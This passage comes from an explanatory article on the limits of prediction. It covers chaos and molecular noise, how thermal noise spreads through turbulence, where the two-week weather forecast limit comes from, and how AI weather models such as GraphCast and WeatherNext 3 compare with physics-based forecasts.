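| Air molecules | 2.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 4,000-fold | less than 1 |

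Billiard balls become unpredictable sooner than bumper cars because they travel much further between collisions relative to their size. An air molecule's position is uncertain by 18 times its radius before it hits anything, so no measurement could determine which molecule it will hit next.

Albrecht and Phillips also argue that quantum noise decides a coin flip. The nerve signals that time the toss and the catch vary by about a millisecond, and one proposed cause is that water molecules jostle the proteins that let electric charge into nerve cells. If the hand moves at 5 metres per second and the flick adds another 5, the coin's time in the air varies by about 0.7 milliseconds, long enough for their coin to make about half a turn and swap heads and tails. But their coin is only 1 cm wide and spins more than 600 times a second. At a more ordinary 40 turns a second, the same variation is 3%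 of a turn and would rarely change the result. The calculation shows how molecular noise could affect everyday events, but not that it decides a typical coin toss.

Berry (2001), in *Chaos and the semiclassical limit of quantum mechanics*, calls it "misleading" to say that chaos amplifies quantum indeterminacy. An isolated, bounded quantum system has separate energy levels, so its motion is a mixture of regular oscillations and cannot stay chaotic forever. Berry estimates that the chaotic tumbling of Saturn's moon Hyperion would die down after about 37 years if the moon were completely isolated. (This assumes a Lyapunov time of 100 days; the 36 days given earlier would shorten it to 13 years.) Hyperion keeps tumbling because it is not isolated. About 10³⁰ photons of sunlight strike it each second, and even one is enough to destroy the wave interference that would suppress the chaos. The estimates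 for billiards and pinball still hold, because real balls are not isolated either, so their quantum uncertainty spreads at the ordinary chaotic rate.

### Thermal noise in turbulent air

A forecaster who treats air as a smooth fluid ignores the random motion of its molecules. The smallest eddies near the ground are about half a millimetre across, and molecular motion gives a parcel of air that size an unpredictable velocity of roughly 5 micrometres per second. The eddies move at about 3 centimetres per second, some 6,000 times faster.

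In 1979, the mathematical physicist David Ruelle proposed that chaos in the smallest eddies would amplify this noise exponentially. Near the ground, those eddies turn over in about 0.02 seconds. If the noise grows by a factor of e in each turnover, it becomes as strong as the eddies' own motion in less than 0.2 seconds. Even if it grows ten times more slowly, this takes under two seconds. Eyink and Goldenfeld trace a related idea to Robert Betchov, who suggested around 1960 that turbulence could amplify thermal agitation in several stages and continually produce unpredictable new eddies from it.

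To find out how long thermal noise takes to reach large eddies, Bandak and colleagues started from the standard equations for a fluid with such noise, which are the Navier–Stokes equations plus a small random stress whose strength depends on the temperature. They chose values typical of the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere: a temperature of 300 kelvin, a largest eddy of 1 km and an energy flow ε of 0.04 watts per kilogram. In the units of the largest eddies, the squared strength of the noise is about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, which seems small enough to justify leaving the noise out.

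For the simulations, the team added equivalent noise to the Sabra shell model. The differences between runs first accumulated slowly, then grew exponentially in the smallest eddies, and then spread to larger and larger ones. Whenever the elapsed time quadrupled, the randomness reached eddies eight times larger. Eddies larger than about 10 cm took the 3.4 turnover times mentioned earlier to become random. For an eddy of size ℓ, that is

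t = 3.4 ε^(−1/3) ℓ^(2/3)

with lengths in metres and times in seconds. For a 1 km eddy, ε^(−1/3) is 2.92 and ℓ^(2/3) is 100, so t is about 990 seconds, or 17 minutes. A 10-metre eddy takes 46 seconds, and a 10-centimetre eddy takes 2 seconds.

The strength of the noise does not appear in this formula, because saturating the smallest eddies takes only seconds of the 17 minutes. Thermal noise only triggers the differences between runs, which then grow far beyond its direct effect. At a scale of a few millimetres, the velocities in different runs eventually differed by 10,000 to 100,000 times more than that effect could explain. Other small disturbances in the air are usually much larger than thermal noise, and Bandak and colleagues expect them to produce the same randomness at large scales.

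Two other groups found similar behaviour. Freitas and colleagues found a time of one turnover for the largest scale, which would be about 5 minutes for the 1 km eddy. Valadão and colleagues ran pairs of simulations from exactly the same state but with different random noise. The runs separated anyway, and once the difference was large enough it grew at the same rate as in the noise-free model. However, both groups also used the Sabra model, so their results could have the same flaw, and the 17-minute figure could change in a real three-dimensional flow.

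### Can rounding error stand in for heat?

Ordinary fluid simulations leave out thermal noise but contain rounding and approximation errors, which chaos also amplifies. If these errors had the same effect as thermal noise, researchers would not need to simulate it separately. Liao and Qin (2025) argue in *Physical significance of artificial numerical noise in direct numerical simulation of turbulence* that the errors and thermal noise are approximately equivalent.

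Liao and Qin simulated a two-dimensional flow twice. One run added a weak random velocity at every time step and kept 260 significant digits, so that arithmetic errors were negligible. The other was an ordinary simulation with 16 digits and no added noise. The two flows soon differed in detail, but their long-run statistics closely agreed, including the rate at which they lost energy and the amount of energy at each scale. The flow started with a symmetry that the exact equations preserve. A high-precision run without noise kept this symmetry to the end, but the ordinary run quickly lost it, which showed that arithmetic errors had taken over.

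McMullen and colleagues objected that a simulation with real thermal noise should contain a range of small scales where heat dominates the motion, and this one did not. They also said that the added noise was many orders of magnitude too weak for any real turbulent flow, and that physical noise has to obey a fixed relation to the fluid's viscosity. Liao and Qin (2025) conceded that the noise was too weak but replied that this did not matter because the flow quickly amplifies it. They added that ordinary simulations show no heat-dominated range either, and that nobody has checked whether numerical errors distort the thermal simulations that do show one.

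The objection holds at small scales. An ordinary simulation has no heat-dominated range because it leaves out the heat, so it provides no evidence against such a range in a real fluid. Liao and Qin have a stronger case at large scales, because the shell models also suggest that the source of the noise hardly matters once the error has grown. But a match in long-run statistics does not show how soon the noise reaches the large eddies, and that timing determines the forecast horizon.

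### Disturbances from outside

Even if a system were measured perfectly, the gravity of everything around it would still act on it. In 1978, Michael Berry estimated how few collisions it takes for molecules to amplify the gravitational effect of one distant electron. Hammett, a physicist at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, cites a textbook exercise on the same problem, in which an electron at the edge of the universe completely changes the paths of air molecules after about 60 collisions.

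A rough calculation gives a similar number. Only the difference in the electron's pull on neighbouring molecules matters, because an equal pull would move them all together. At a distance of 10 billion light years, this difference moves two neighbours apart by about 10⁻¹⁴⁵ metres between collisions. Each collision multiplies this error by several hundred, so it reaches the size of a molecule after about 50 collisions, which take less than 10 nanoseconds.

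This calculation treats molecules as tiny billiard balls with exact positions. Quantum uncertainty makes a real air molecule unpredictable before its first collision is over, so the electron's gravity makes no practical difference to the forecast. For actual billiard balls, gravity limits the forecast sooner than quantum uncertainty does. The gravity of a 70-kilogram person who steps up to within a metre of the table shifts a ball by about 2 nanometres during one second of travel. If each collision multiplies this error by 70, it reaches the size of a ball after about four collisions, well before the quantum limit of eight. The forecaster could allow for one person, but would have to account for every moving object nearby to reach the quantum limit.

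### Where microscopic noise stays small

Noise ruins a forecast only if the system amplifies it to the scale the forecaster cares about. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, each unpredictable after a single collision, yet their random motions average out so well that the pressure fluctuates by only about one part in 100 billion. Albrecht and Phillips give the example of a computer built so that quantum fluctuations in its particles don't affect its calculations. Even when it simulates a chaotic gas, the same input always produces the same output.

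Friction can also remove a disturbance. Valadão and colleagues repeated their test of a butterfly-sized disturbance with thermal noise switched on. The disturbance shrank until it was as weak as the noise. From then on, the runs separated as they would have without the disturbance.

Where small errors grow slowly, larger disturbances ruin the forecast first. By Laskar's rule of thumb, an atom-wide error in the Earth's position would take about 210 million years to grow to the distance between the Earth and the Sun, but asteroids make the orbit unpredictable long before then. Hammett notes that even full amplification has limits, since butterflies might move a July rainstorm in New York by two days but cannot make it snow there in July.

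### Would a finer measurement disturb the system?

The light used to measure a single molecule's position can substantially change its motion. Locating an object to within the width of an atom takes X-rays with a wavelength of about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. One such photon can change an air molecule's speed by about 140 metres per second, more than a third of its typical speed, but it changes the speed of an 80-gram pinball by only about 10⁻²² metres per second. The rotational energy of Saturn's moon Hyperion is about 10³⁸ times the energy of a photon of visible light, so astronomers can watch Hyperion without affecting its tumbling.

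Air falls between these extremes. To reach the thermal limit, instruments would have to measure every half-millimetre parcel without changing its velocity by more than a few micrometres per second. A cubic kilometre contains about 6 × 10¹⁸ such parcels, and physical probes among them would change the air's velocity by far more than that. Measuring more precisely than the thermal limit would not improve the forecast, because molecular motion adds new noise as soon as the measurement ends. In the tests by Valadão and colleagues, adding a starting error smaller than the thermal velocity did not change the result.

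Even reaching that limit would hardly be worthwhile. If instruments already measured every eddy larger than 10 cm, extending their coverage to the smallest eddies would add about 2 seconds to a 17-minute forecast of the 1 km eddy, according to the formula of Bandak and colleagues.

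## Where does the two-week limit on weather forecasts come from?

Meteorologists often say that nobody will ever forecast day-to-day weather more than about two weeks ahead. A committee first arrived at this figure in 1966, using a few crude computer models. Its reasoning has not held up well, but simulations with far better models have produced similar estimates.

### The committee's estimate

In the early 1960s, meteorologists were planning the Global Atmospheric Research Program, an international project to observe the whole atmosphere, and needed arguments for funding it. A panel under Jule Charney set out to determine how far ahead useful forecasts were possible. Shen, Pielke and colleagues (2023) recount this history in *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere*, partly from Lorenz's later accounts.

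The few models of the global atmosphere that existed disagreed about how fast small errors grow. Errors did not grow in Leith's model, doubled in 10 days in Smagorinsky's, and doubled in 5 days in Mintz's. According to *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit*, the weather in Smagorinsky's model was almost periodic for the first 30 days, unlike the real atmosphere. Once it became irregular, errors doubled every 6 or 7 days. Meteorologists came to accept Mintz's figure of 5 days.

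With that doubling time, a temperature error of 1°C grows to 2.6°C after one week and 7°C after two. After 30 days it would reach 64°C, though a real error would level off long before that. One-week forecasts therefore looked promising, one-month forecasts looked hopeless, and two-week forecasts were borderline. The panel put the limit at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer". In one set of the panel's own experiments, forecasts for the Northern Hemisphere lost all skill after 19, 26 or 29 days, depending on the pattern of the starting error.

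By 1970 the accepted doubling time had fallen from five days to about three, and Judt (2018), in *Insights into Atmospheric Predictability through Global Convection-Permitting Model Simulations*, puts more recent estimates at 1.2 to 1.7 days. The early models were too coarse to include the small motions in which errors grow fastest. *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026) points out that a doubling time for large-scale weather is therefore only an upper limit for smaller structures. At 1.5 days per doubling, the panel's 1°C error would reach 7°C in about four days instead of two weeks. Forecasts today remain useful for longer than that because forecasters have greatly reduced the starting error.

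Many meteorologists credit the two-week limit to Lorenz's 1969 work, but Lorenz estimated "perhaps three weeks" and warned that he could not rigorously defend all the assumptions behind that figure. Shen and colleagues object that his 1969 model leaves out friction, radiation and baroclinic instability, the process by which low-pressure systems draw energy from the temperature contrast between the tropics and the poles. The model also treats every part of the globe alike.

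In 1984, Lorenz ran the 1969 model with its original energy spectrum and again with a gap in the spectrum. Motions 625 to 1,250 kilometres across became unpredictable after 1.5 days in the first run and 6 days in the second. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* concludes that the two-week figure is a reasonable extrapolation from 1960s models but not a law of physics.

This criticism shows that neither the panel nor Lorenz established a fixed limit, but not that the true limit is much longer. Shen and colleagues cite successful predictions of Indian monsoon rainfall about 20 days ahead and of a sudden warming of the stratosphere more than two weeks ahead. They acknowledge that such cases may be exceptional and that the most advanced models still give limits of roughly two weeks.

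### How storms spoil the forecast

Newer models include moist convection, which Lorenz's 1969 model lacked. When humid air rises, its water vapour condenses and releases heat, which makes the air rise faster. A tiny difference in temperature can therefore change where a thunderstorm forms or how strong it becomes.

In 2007, Fuqing Zhang and colleagues proposed that errors grow from storms to large weather systems in three stages. Baumgart and colleagues later measured how much each process contributed, and Groot and Riemer (2025) summarise the timings in *When tiny convective spread affects a midlatitude jet*. Convection dominates error growth for the first 12 hours, as storms develop differently in each run. Over the next 36 hours, air flowing out of the tops of the storms spreads the error. A stronger storm pushes slightly further against the edge of the jet stream, the band of fast wind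 high above the middle latitudes. Gravity waves, ripples that travel through the air, also carry the error away from the storms, and the surrounding winds adjust to the extra heat in about 12 hours. From then on, the large-scale winds amplify the error and carry it downstream.

Judt tracked the growth of small errors in a global model with a 4-kilometre grid, fine enough to simulate large thunderstorms directly. In three experiments on the weather of October and November 2012, he compared two runs that were identical except for random temperature differences of about 0.01°C added to one of them. At first the energy of the error doubled in less than an hour, and within two days it had grown at least a thousandfold. Between days 3 and 10 it doubled about every 1.6 days. By day 5 the error had spread through the whole troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where nearly all weather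 occurs.

The error between the twin simulations saturated on day 17. Only one pair ran long enough to show this, so Judt gives the limit as two to three weeks. Hosansky (2019) reports in *Confronting the unpredictable* that the twins stayed close for only about six days, so the forecast was useful for a much shorter time.

Judt also compared two imaginary forecasters, one who knows the atmosphere at every scale apart from slight random noise and one who knows only the large weather systems. The first could forecast at most two days further ahead. This fits the eddy-turnover argument, in which the small scales add little to the total forecast range. However, the errors in Judt's runs grew at all scales at once rather than spreading from one scale to the next.

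Individual storms don't always follow the three stages. Groot and Riemer simulated three storm systems near the jet stream over Europe in June 2019, in 51 runs with a thousandth of the usual starting uncertainty. All three systems developed differently from run to run, but only one clearly spread its error to the jet stream and the weather downstream. The second disturbed the winds above it, but the nearby jet was unusually straight and hardly responded. The third showed almost no sign of the later stages. Heat radiation from the storms' high clouds also kept adding to the error after the storms had stopped releasing heat. The three-stage account therefore describes average behaviour, and a storm's effect on the wider forecast depends on where it forms.

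### What a better starting state would gain

The best-known modern estimate comes from Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*. They used a 9-kilometre model with more than 900 million grid points from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). They ran two ensembles of ten 20-day forecasts from each of six start dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. The starting states in one ensemble differed by as much as the real uncertainty at the time, and those in the other differed by a tenth as much.

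With realistic starting uncertainty, the error saturated after 10 to 12 days and the anomaly correlation fell to 0.6 after about 10 days. With a tenth of that uncertainty, the error saturated after 14 to 15 days and the correlation fell to 0.6 after 13 to 15 days. Reducing the starting uncertainty tenfold would therefore extend the forecast by up to five days.

Two forecasts for early January 2016, started 15 days earlier from almost the same state, turned out very different, and both were wrong. Northern Europe was unusually cold, which the main forecast missed. The second forecast predicted slightly warmer weather than normal there and extreme cold across most of the United States.

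Zhang and colleagues fitted the error growth with a short equation:

dε/dt = (αε + β)(1 − ε)

Here ε is the size of the error as a fraction of its saturated value, α is the rate at which large weather systems amplify it, and β is the rate at which small-scale processes such as storms create new error. If β is zero, small errors grow as in ordinary chaos. If β is positive, even an error of zero grows to a given size ε after a finite time:

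T = (1/(α + β)) ln[(αε + β)/(β(1 − ε))]

Once the starting error is as small as β/α, removing it completely extends the forecast by only about one doubling time. In the fitted equation, a starting error of one part in 10 billion gave almost the same curve as the ensemble with a tenth of the usual uncertainty. Any further improvement would extend the forecast by only hours or even minutes.

The first extra days of forecast are much easier to gain than the last. Zhang and colleagues infer that cutting today's starting error by 20% could add one day and cutting it by 50% could add two. The full gain of up to five days requires a cut of about 90%.

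Selz, Riemer and Craig (2022), in *The Transition from Practical to Intrinsic Predictability of Midlatitude Weather*, found a similar gain with a different model. They took 12 real weather situations and reduced the starting uncertainty in steps from 100% to 0.1% of its current size. Their grid cells were 40 kilometres wide, too coarse to simulate individual thunderstorms, so they added random variations to represent them. A perfect start extended the forecast by 4 to 5 days, and reducing the starting error by 90% achieved almost all of that gain.

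The main cause of error growth depends on the size of the starting errors. With today's starting errors, large-scale winds amplify errors already present in the forecast's large weather systems, and storms add little on average. When starting errors are below about a tenth of today's, heat released in storm clouds becomes the main cause. Thunderstorms therefore set the ultimate limit, but they are not the main reason an average forecast fails today.

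### How far forecasts have come

Zhang and colleagues estimated that ECMWF's forecasts were useful up to about 10 days ahead, compared with 7 days three decades earlier. They measured this by the anomaly correlation of the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about 5.5 kilometres up. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere improved more, because satellites made up for its sparse network of ground stations and balloons.

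A seven-day forecast is now as accurate as a four-day forecast was 30 years ago, according to Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024). Zhang and colleagues report that five-day forecasts of Atlantic hurricane positions had a smaller average error in 2016 than two-day forecasts had in 1990.

Progress was a little slower by a stricter test. In *Predictability constraints on medium-range weather prediction*, Craig and Selz count the days until the anomaly correlation falls below 0.8 instead of 0.6. By that standard, ECMWF's forecasts gained 1.1 days between 2002 and 2018, or about 0.7 days per decade.

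Craig and Selz also estimate how much longer forecasts could stay useful. They count a forecast as useful until the energy of the wind error reaches half its saturated value. By this measure, ECMWF's forecasts last about 7 days. A perfect model would extend them to 8.5 days, and a perfect model with a nearly perfect starting state would extend them to 13. The 7 days is shorter than Zhang's 10 at least partly because winds vary more over short distances than the height of a pressure level does. Both groups still find that better starting data could add about 3 to 5 days.

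### Why one number cannot cover all weather

The limit is much shorter for smaller weather systems. In Zhang's runs with a tenth of today's starting error, wind errors saturated in less than 3 days for motions smaller than 200 kilometres, less than 5 days for those below 400 kilometres and less than 10 days for those below 1,000 kilometres. Individual thunderstorms can become unpredictable within hours. In Judt's simulation, errors in motions larger than about 8,000 kilometres had not fully saturated after 20 days, but these motions include waves that stay in roughly the same place, which a forecaster could partly predict from long-run averages.

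The limit also depends on the variable and the altitude. Zhang and colleagues expect much shorter limits for rainfall rates and vertical air motion than for horizontal winds, because rainfall and vertical motion vary far more over short distances. Judt found that errors grew more slowly in the stratosphere, the layer above the troposphere, and had not saturated after 20 days.

The usual scores can also understate how useful a forecast is. In Judt's experiment, both runs of one twin pair had Typhoon Son-Tinh in almost the same place after seven and a half days, although errors at the scale of the storm's details were close to saturation. Judt's scores compare the runs point by point, so a slightly misplaced storm produces a large error even when the storm is otherwise forecast well.

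The tropics appear to have a longer limit. Shen and colleagues report that Judt's *Atmospheric predictability of the tropics, middle latitudes, and polar regions* (2020) found a horizon of more than 20 days there, compared with a little over two weeks elsewhere. The tropics lack the baroclinic instability that amplifies errors in the middle latitudes.

In practice, short-term tropical forecasts are often poor. *Mid-Latitude Versus Tropical Scales of Predictability and Their Implications* (2025) finds the same weakness in machine-learning models and suggests that it comes from the atmosphere rather than from how forecasters build their systems. But Judt's 2020 study suggests that models able to simulate storms directly could exploit the tropics' longer predictability horizon. Both could be partly right, since tropical showers are small and short-lived while the larger patterns around them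 change slowly.

Craig and Selz mapped these differences with a much larger set of simulations in *Flow-dependence of the intrinsic predictability limit and its relevance to forecast busts* (2025). For each of 183 start dates, spaced four days apart over two years, they ran 20 simulations at each of three levels of starting error. In preliminary results, the tropics again had the longest limit and the most room for improvement, especially over the Indian Ocean. In the northern middle latitudes, better starting data would improve forecasts much less in summer than in winter.

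The map for nearly perfect starts was similar to the map for today's errors. The researchers had expected the two to differ, because storms drive the early growth of errors after a nearly perfect start, while large-scale winds drive the early growth of today's errors. The likely reason for the similarity is that the rapid storm-driven stage lasts only about a day, so the large-scale growth rate in each region and season largely sets the horizon. Better starting data would therefore help most in places and seasons where forecasts are already good.

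### Can a model reveal the atmosphere's limit?

Nobody can rerun the real atmosphere from a slightly different starting state, so these estimates all use a model instead. Lorenz tried to avoid this in 1969 by comparing pairs of similar weather patterns from past records. No pairs were close enough to show how small errors grow, so he extrapolated with an assumed formula and estimated that small errors double in less than three days.

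The main simulations agree fairly well, although they define the limit differently:

| Study | Grid spacing | Experiments | Definition of the limit | Today's starting error | Nearly perfect start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 9 km | 6 dates, 10 runs each | Error saturates | 10–12 days | 14–15 days |
| Judt | 4 km | 3 twin pairs | Error saturates | not tested | about 17 days |
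| Craig and Selz | 40 km | 12 dates, 5 runs each | Error energy reaches half of saturation | 8.5 days | 13 days |

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The models share basic physics and many approximations, and none can simulate the small eddies inside clouds. Zhang's six start dates also fall in two groups of three consecutive days, so they sample only two periods of weather. Zhang and colleagues reply that each hemisphere contains 5 to 10 separate weather systems at any time, and that the results barely changed when they left out the regions with extreme weather.

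Models that leave out detail have usually made the atmosphere look too predictable. Shen and colleagues cite an experiment in which errors took 65 to 70 days to saturate in a simplified model but only 20 to 25 days in the full version. Selz and colleagues found that forecasts with nearly perfect initial conditions stayed useful 5 to 10% longer when the model omitted the random variations that represented storms. Craig and Selz compared their coarse model with a 2.5-kilometre simulation and found that the coarse model greatly underestimated early error growth without those variations.

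Zhang and colleagues therefore think their own limit may be slightly too long. But extra detail doesn't always shorten the horizon. When Zhang's team ran one pair of 10-day forecasts with a 3-kilometre American model, the errors grew at much the same rate as in the 9-kilometre model. Lorenz suggested in 1982 that including missing processes could even lengthen the horizon. A changing ocean, which neither Judt's model nor the American one included, might lengthen it.

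Real forecasts provide a check on part of the estimate. Zhang's ensemble with realistic starting errors lost useful skill against observations after about 10 days, much as ECMWF's daily forecasts do. In the ensemble with smaller starting errors, the error took 3 to 4 days to reach the level of today's starting errors and then grew in the same way. Only those first few days remain untested, because no real forecast has ever started from such an accurate state.

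Those few days matter most for the claim that the limit is absolute. Judt found that errors in the height of the 500-hectopascal level doubled about every 42 hours once large weather systems dominated. If smaller errors grew at that rate too, cutting the initial error tenfold would add 5.8 days, only slightly more than in the simulations, and the total would still be about 16 days. Cutting it a hundredfold would add 11.6 days, but the simulations with storms suggest that the second tenfold cut would add almost nothing. The two-week figure is therefore fairly safe for any improvement in measurement that forecasters can expect soon, but the claim that no measurement could ever extend forecasts far beyond it depends on simulated storms.

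## Have AI weather models broken the two-week limit?

No AI model has yet produced useful forecasts of day-to-day weather more than two weeks ahead in real time. The best ones outperform physics-based models by only about a day of lead time. In one experiment, an AI model stayed close to the real weather for almost four weeks, but the researchers had used the weather of those weeks to choose its starting state. Researchers disagree about whether this result means the atmosphere is more predictable than storm simulations suggest, or that AI models leave out what makes it unpredictable.

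### How an AI model makes a forecast

A physics-based model calculates winds, heat and moisture from equations and has to advance in short time steps. ICON, a model developed by the German Weather Service and the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, takes 4.5-second steps on a 2.5-kilometre grid, so six hours of weather require 4,800 steps. GraphCast, an AI model from Google DeepMind, covers six hours in one step. It takes two snapshots of the global atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the snapshot six hours after the second. Each prediction becomes the newest input for the next step, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps.

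GraphCast is a neural network that contains no equations of motion. Its developers trained it on the ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2015, adjusting millions of internal numbers until its output matched the recorded weather as closely as possible. The training penalised squared errors, which favours a slightly blurred forecast when details are uncertain.

Newer models produce ensembles instead. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's latest model, which predicts each six-hour window from the two before it. Random noise inside the network makes every run different, and 64 runs make up a 15-day forecast. The training score compares the whole range of forecasts with what happened, so blurring them into an average doesn't improve it. The model also uses satellite images directly, so it can start a new forecast every hour.

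### How good the forecasts are now

Developers often test AI models on old reanalysis data. *RealBench* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that these tests don't match real forecasting, because a reanalysis includes observations that arrive too late for a forecaster to use. Real-time results are therefore a fairer guide to how well the models forecast.

ECMWF has run an AI system, AIFS, alongside its physics-based system, IFS, since 2025. Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that AIFS's errors in the medium range (up to 15 days) are typically 5 to 15% smaller than those of IFS. Its rain forecasts are as good as those IFS makes half a day to a day later. It also predicts the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately but underestimates their strength. According to Haiden's *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (2026), ECMWF has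 cut errors by 40% since 1985 in its five-day forecasts of temperature at an altitude of about 1.5 kilometres, and AIFS cuts them by another 10%. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* says IFS remains indispensable for fine detail because its grid spacing is 9 kilometres, compared with 31 for AIFS.

Rasp and colleagues compared WeatherNext 3 with the newest version of AIFS from 1 July to 11 August 2026. In the first week of the forecast, WeatherNext 3's errors above the surface were on average about 10% smaller than those of AIFS. Six weeks is a short test, but Google reports that Brightband, which independently tracks weather models in real time, also ranks WeatherNext 3 as the most accurate global model.

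These percentages correspond to modest gains in lead time, all within the two-week limit. Rasp and colleagues estimate that WeatherNext 3's 5% improvement on its predecessor, which is a little over a year older, adds about 6 hours. That is more than twice the historical pace of one day per decade. If the same conversion holds for the other comparisons, WeatherNext 3 is roughly a day ahead of the physics-based IFS.

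ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) describes an experimental AI system that forecasts up to six weeks ahead and matches the skill of the physics-based ensemble from the second week to the sixth. But the system predicts whether a week is likely to be milder or wetter than usual, not the weather on a given day. ECMWF still expects most of the information in the starting state to be lost after about two weeks.

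### A four-week forecast made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, asked how far ahead GraphCast could forecast from the best possible starting state. Because GraphCast is a neural network, they could work backwards through the whole forecast and calculate how a small change in any starting number would change the final error. Most physics-based models don't allow this.

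Their method has five steps:

1. Start GraphCast from the ERA5 state and forecast two days.
2. Compare the forecast with what happened, at every six-hour step, and combine the differences into one error score, L.
3. Calculate the gradient ∂L/∂x, which gives the effect on L of a small change in each number of the starting state x.
4. Replace x with x − η ∂L/∂x, where η is a small number, so that every starting value moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error.
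5. Repeat up to 100 times, then lengthen the forecast by three days and begin again from the improved start.

This is gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks, except that the network stays fixed and only the starting state changes. Vonich and Hakim lengthened the forecast gradually because the error of a long forecast depends on the starting state in too complicated a way for gradient descent to reduce it all at once.

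They applied the method to 732 start times, two for each day of 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. Each time they used the following 14 days of weather. At ten days, the squared error was on average 86% lower than in forecasts from the original ERA5 states, and at least 77% lower in every case. An 86% reduction in squared error makes the typical error about 63% lower.

For 61 of the start times, they used more precise arithmetic and the following 32 days of weather. The anomaly correlation for the height of the 500-hectopascal level stayed above 0.6 for 27.5 days, and a statistically detectable signal remained until day 33. Most of the forecast fields remained about as varied as real weather, so blurring does not explain the result. Another twelve cases with a different reanalysis gave similar improvements.

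The method cannot produce a real forecast because it needs future weather as input. To calculate the best starting conditions for 1 January, a forecaster would need to know the weather until early February. The 27.5-day figure falls within the 32 days of weather that the optimiser had already used, and the 33-day figure exceeds them by only one day. The figures therefore measure how closely GraphCast can be made to fit known weather.

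The 14-day experiment is closer to a real forecast because GraphCast kept running for weeks after the last weather data the optimiser had used. From day 14 the errors grew at an ordinary rate, and the advantage over the uncorrected forecasts disappeared near day 30, about 16 days after that data ended.

On average, the optimiser strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Other evidence suggests that ERA5 makes this circulation too weak, so this change may correct a real error. A forecaster could apply the average correction without knowing the future weather, but when Vonich and Hakim added it to every starting state, the error fell by only 1 to 2%. Nearly all the improvement came from corrections specific to each date.

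If those corrections brought the starting state closer to the true atmosphere, they should also help other models. Vonich and Hakim tried all 732 corrected states in Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. At four days, the squared error fell by 62% in GraphCast but only 21% in Pangu-Weather, and some Pangu-Weather forecasts became worse. The corrections were at a slight disadvantage in Pangu-Weather, which accepts only one of GraphCast's two snapshots, has no input for vertical air motion and uses a finer grid. Even so, the difference in improvement suggests that many of the corrections compensate for GraphCast's faults.

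### One part in a billion

Vonich and Hakim also ran identical-twin experiments with GraphCast. After the first few days, small differences doubled about once a day. Thirty days therefore allow 30 doublings, and

2³⁰ ≈ 1.07 billion

To keep a temperature error below 1°C for 30 days, a forecaster would have to know the starting state to about a billionth of a degree, at least for the patterns of error that grow. The optimiser's corrections were larger, about the size of the usual errors in a starting state, but it had to set them extremely precisely.

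The researchers' own calculations had this problem. Ordinary 32-bit numbers hold about seven significant digits, enough for an error to double 24 times at most. In practice, rounding errors made it hardly worthwhile to optimise beyond 14 days, so the longer experiment needed 64-bit numbers.

For a real forecaster, the difficulty is measuring the atmosphere accurately enough. Before AI models arrived, ECMWF's forecasts were useful for about 10 days. Extending that to 27.5 days would give errors time to double another 17.5 times, so the starting state would have to be about 185,000 times more accurate than it is now. This assumes that the model is perfect and that small errors grow no faster than large ones. If storms amplify small errors faster, even that accuracy would not be enough.

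### Tiny errors in AI models

Unlike in the storm simulations, the errors in GraphCast's twins did not grow unusually fast at the start. Selz and Craig (2023) had found the same in Pangu-Weather in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*. Taken literally, Pangu-Weather would imply that better measurements could extend forecasts indefinitely.

*Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (Selz and Craig, 2026) extended the test to six AI models and compared them with ICON. Five of the six use AI for the whole forecast. The sixth, NeuralGCM, calculates large-scale air flow from equations and uses AI for smaller processes such as storms. Selz and Craig ran each model five times from the weather of 26 June 2021, when there were strong thunderstorms over North America. The differences between the runs' starting conditions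 were only 0.1% as large as today's uncertainty about those conditions.

In the 2.5-kilometre version of ICON, the energy of the error grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly where it was raining. After two days, the growth slowed to about one doubling a day. In Pangu-Weather and a larger model, Aurora, the error grew only slowly from the beginning. In GraphCast, tiny errors grew quickly at first, but this was due to rounding errors in the computer.

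Several details showed that the fast growth came from rounding errors. The differences between runs were spread evenly around the globe instead of clustering in rainy areas. At small scales, they stopped growing at less than a tenth of the level at which real errors saturate. In NeuralGCM and another model, FourCastNet, the fast growth disappeared when the researchers switched from graphics processors, which use less precise arithmetic, to ordinary ones.

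To look for a limit, Selz and Craig varied the starting error in ten steps from 100% to 0.1% of today's. They counted the days until the error energy reached a quarter of its saturated value:

| Model | Early growth of tiny errors | Limit as the starting error shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | Fast, in areas of rain | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | Slow | None |
| FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors | Slow | None |
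| GraphCast on graphics processors | Fast, from numerical noise | About 15 days |
| GraphCast on ordinary processors | Fast, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
| NeuralGCM on graphics processors | Fast, from numerical noise | About 17 days |
| GenCast and FourCastNet on graphics processors | Slightly raised, from numerical noise | Unclear; levels off only at the smallest errors |

The test used a single start date, and the 2.5-kilometre version of ICON required too much computation to include in the search for a limit. The limit of 12 to 13 days therefore comes from versions with grids of 20 to 80 kilometres, which represent storms by simplified formulas. Even the 80-kilometre version had a limit, and its output is about as smooth as that of most of the AI models, so a lack of fine detail cannot fully explain why the AI models have no limit.

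According to Selz and Craig, the missing effect hardly matters for everyday forecasting, because AI models reproduce the growth of today's much larger starting errors well. It becomes a problem when researchers use such a model to find out how predictable the atmosphere is.

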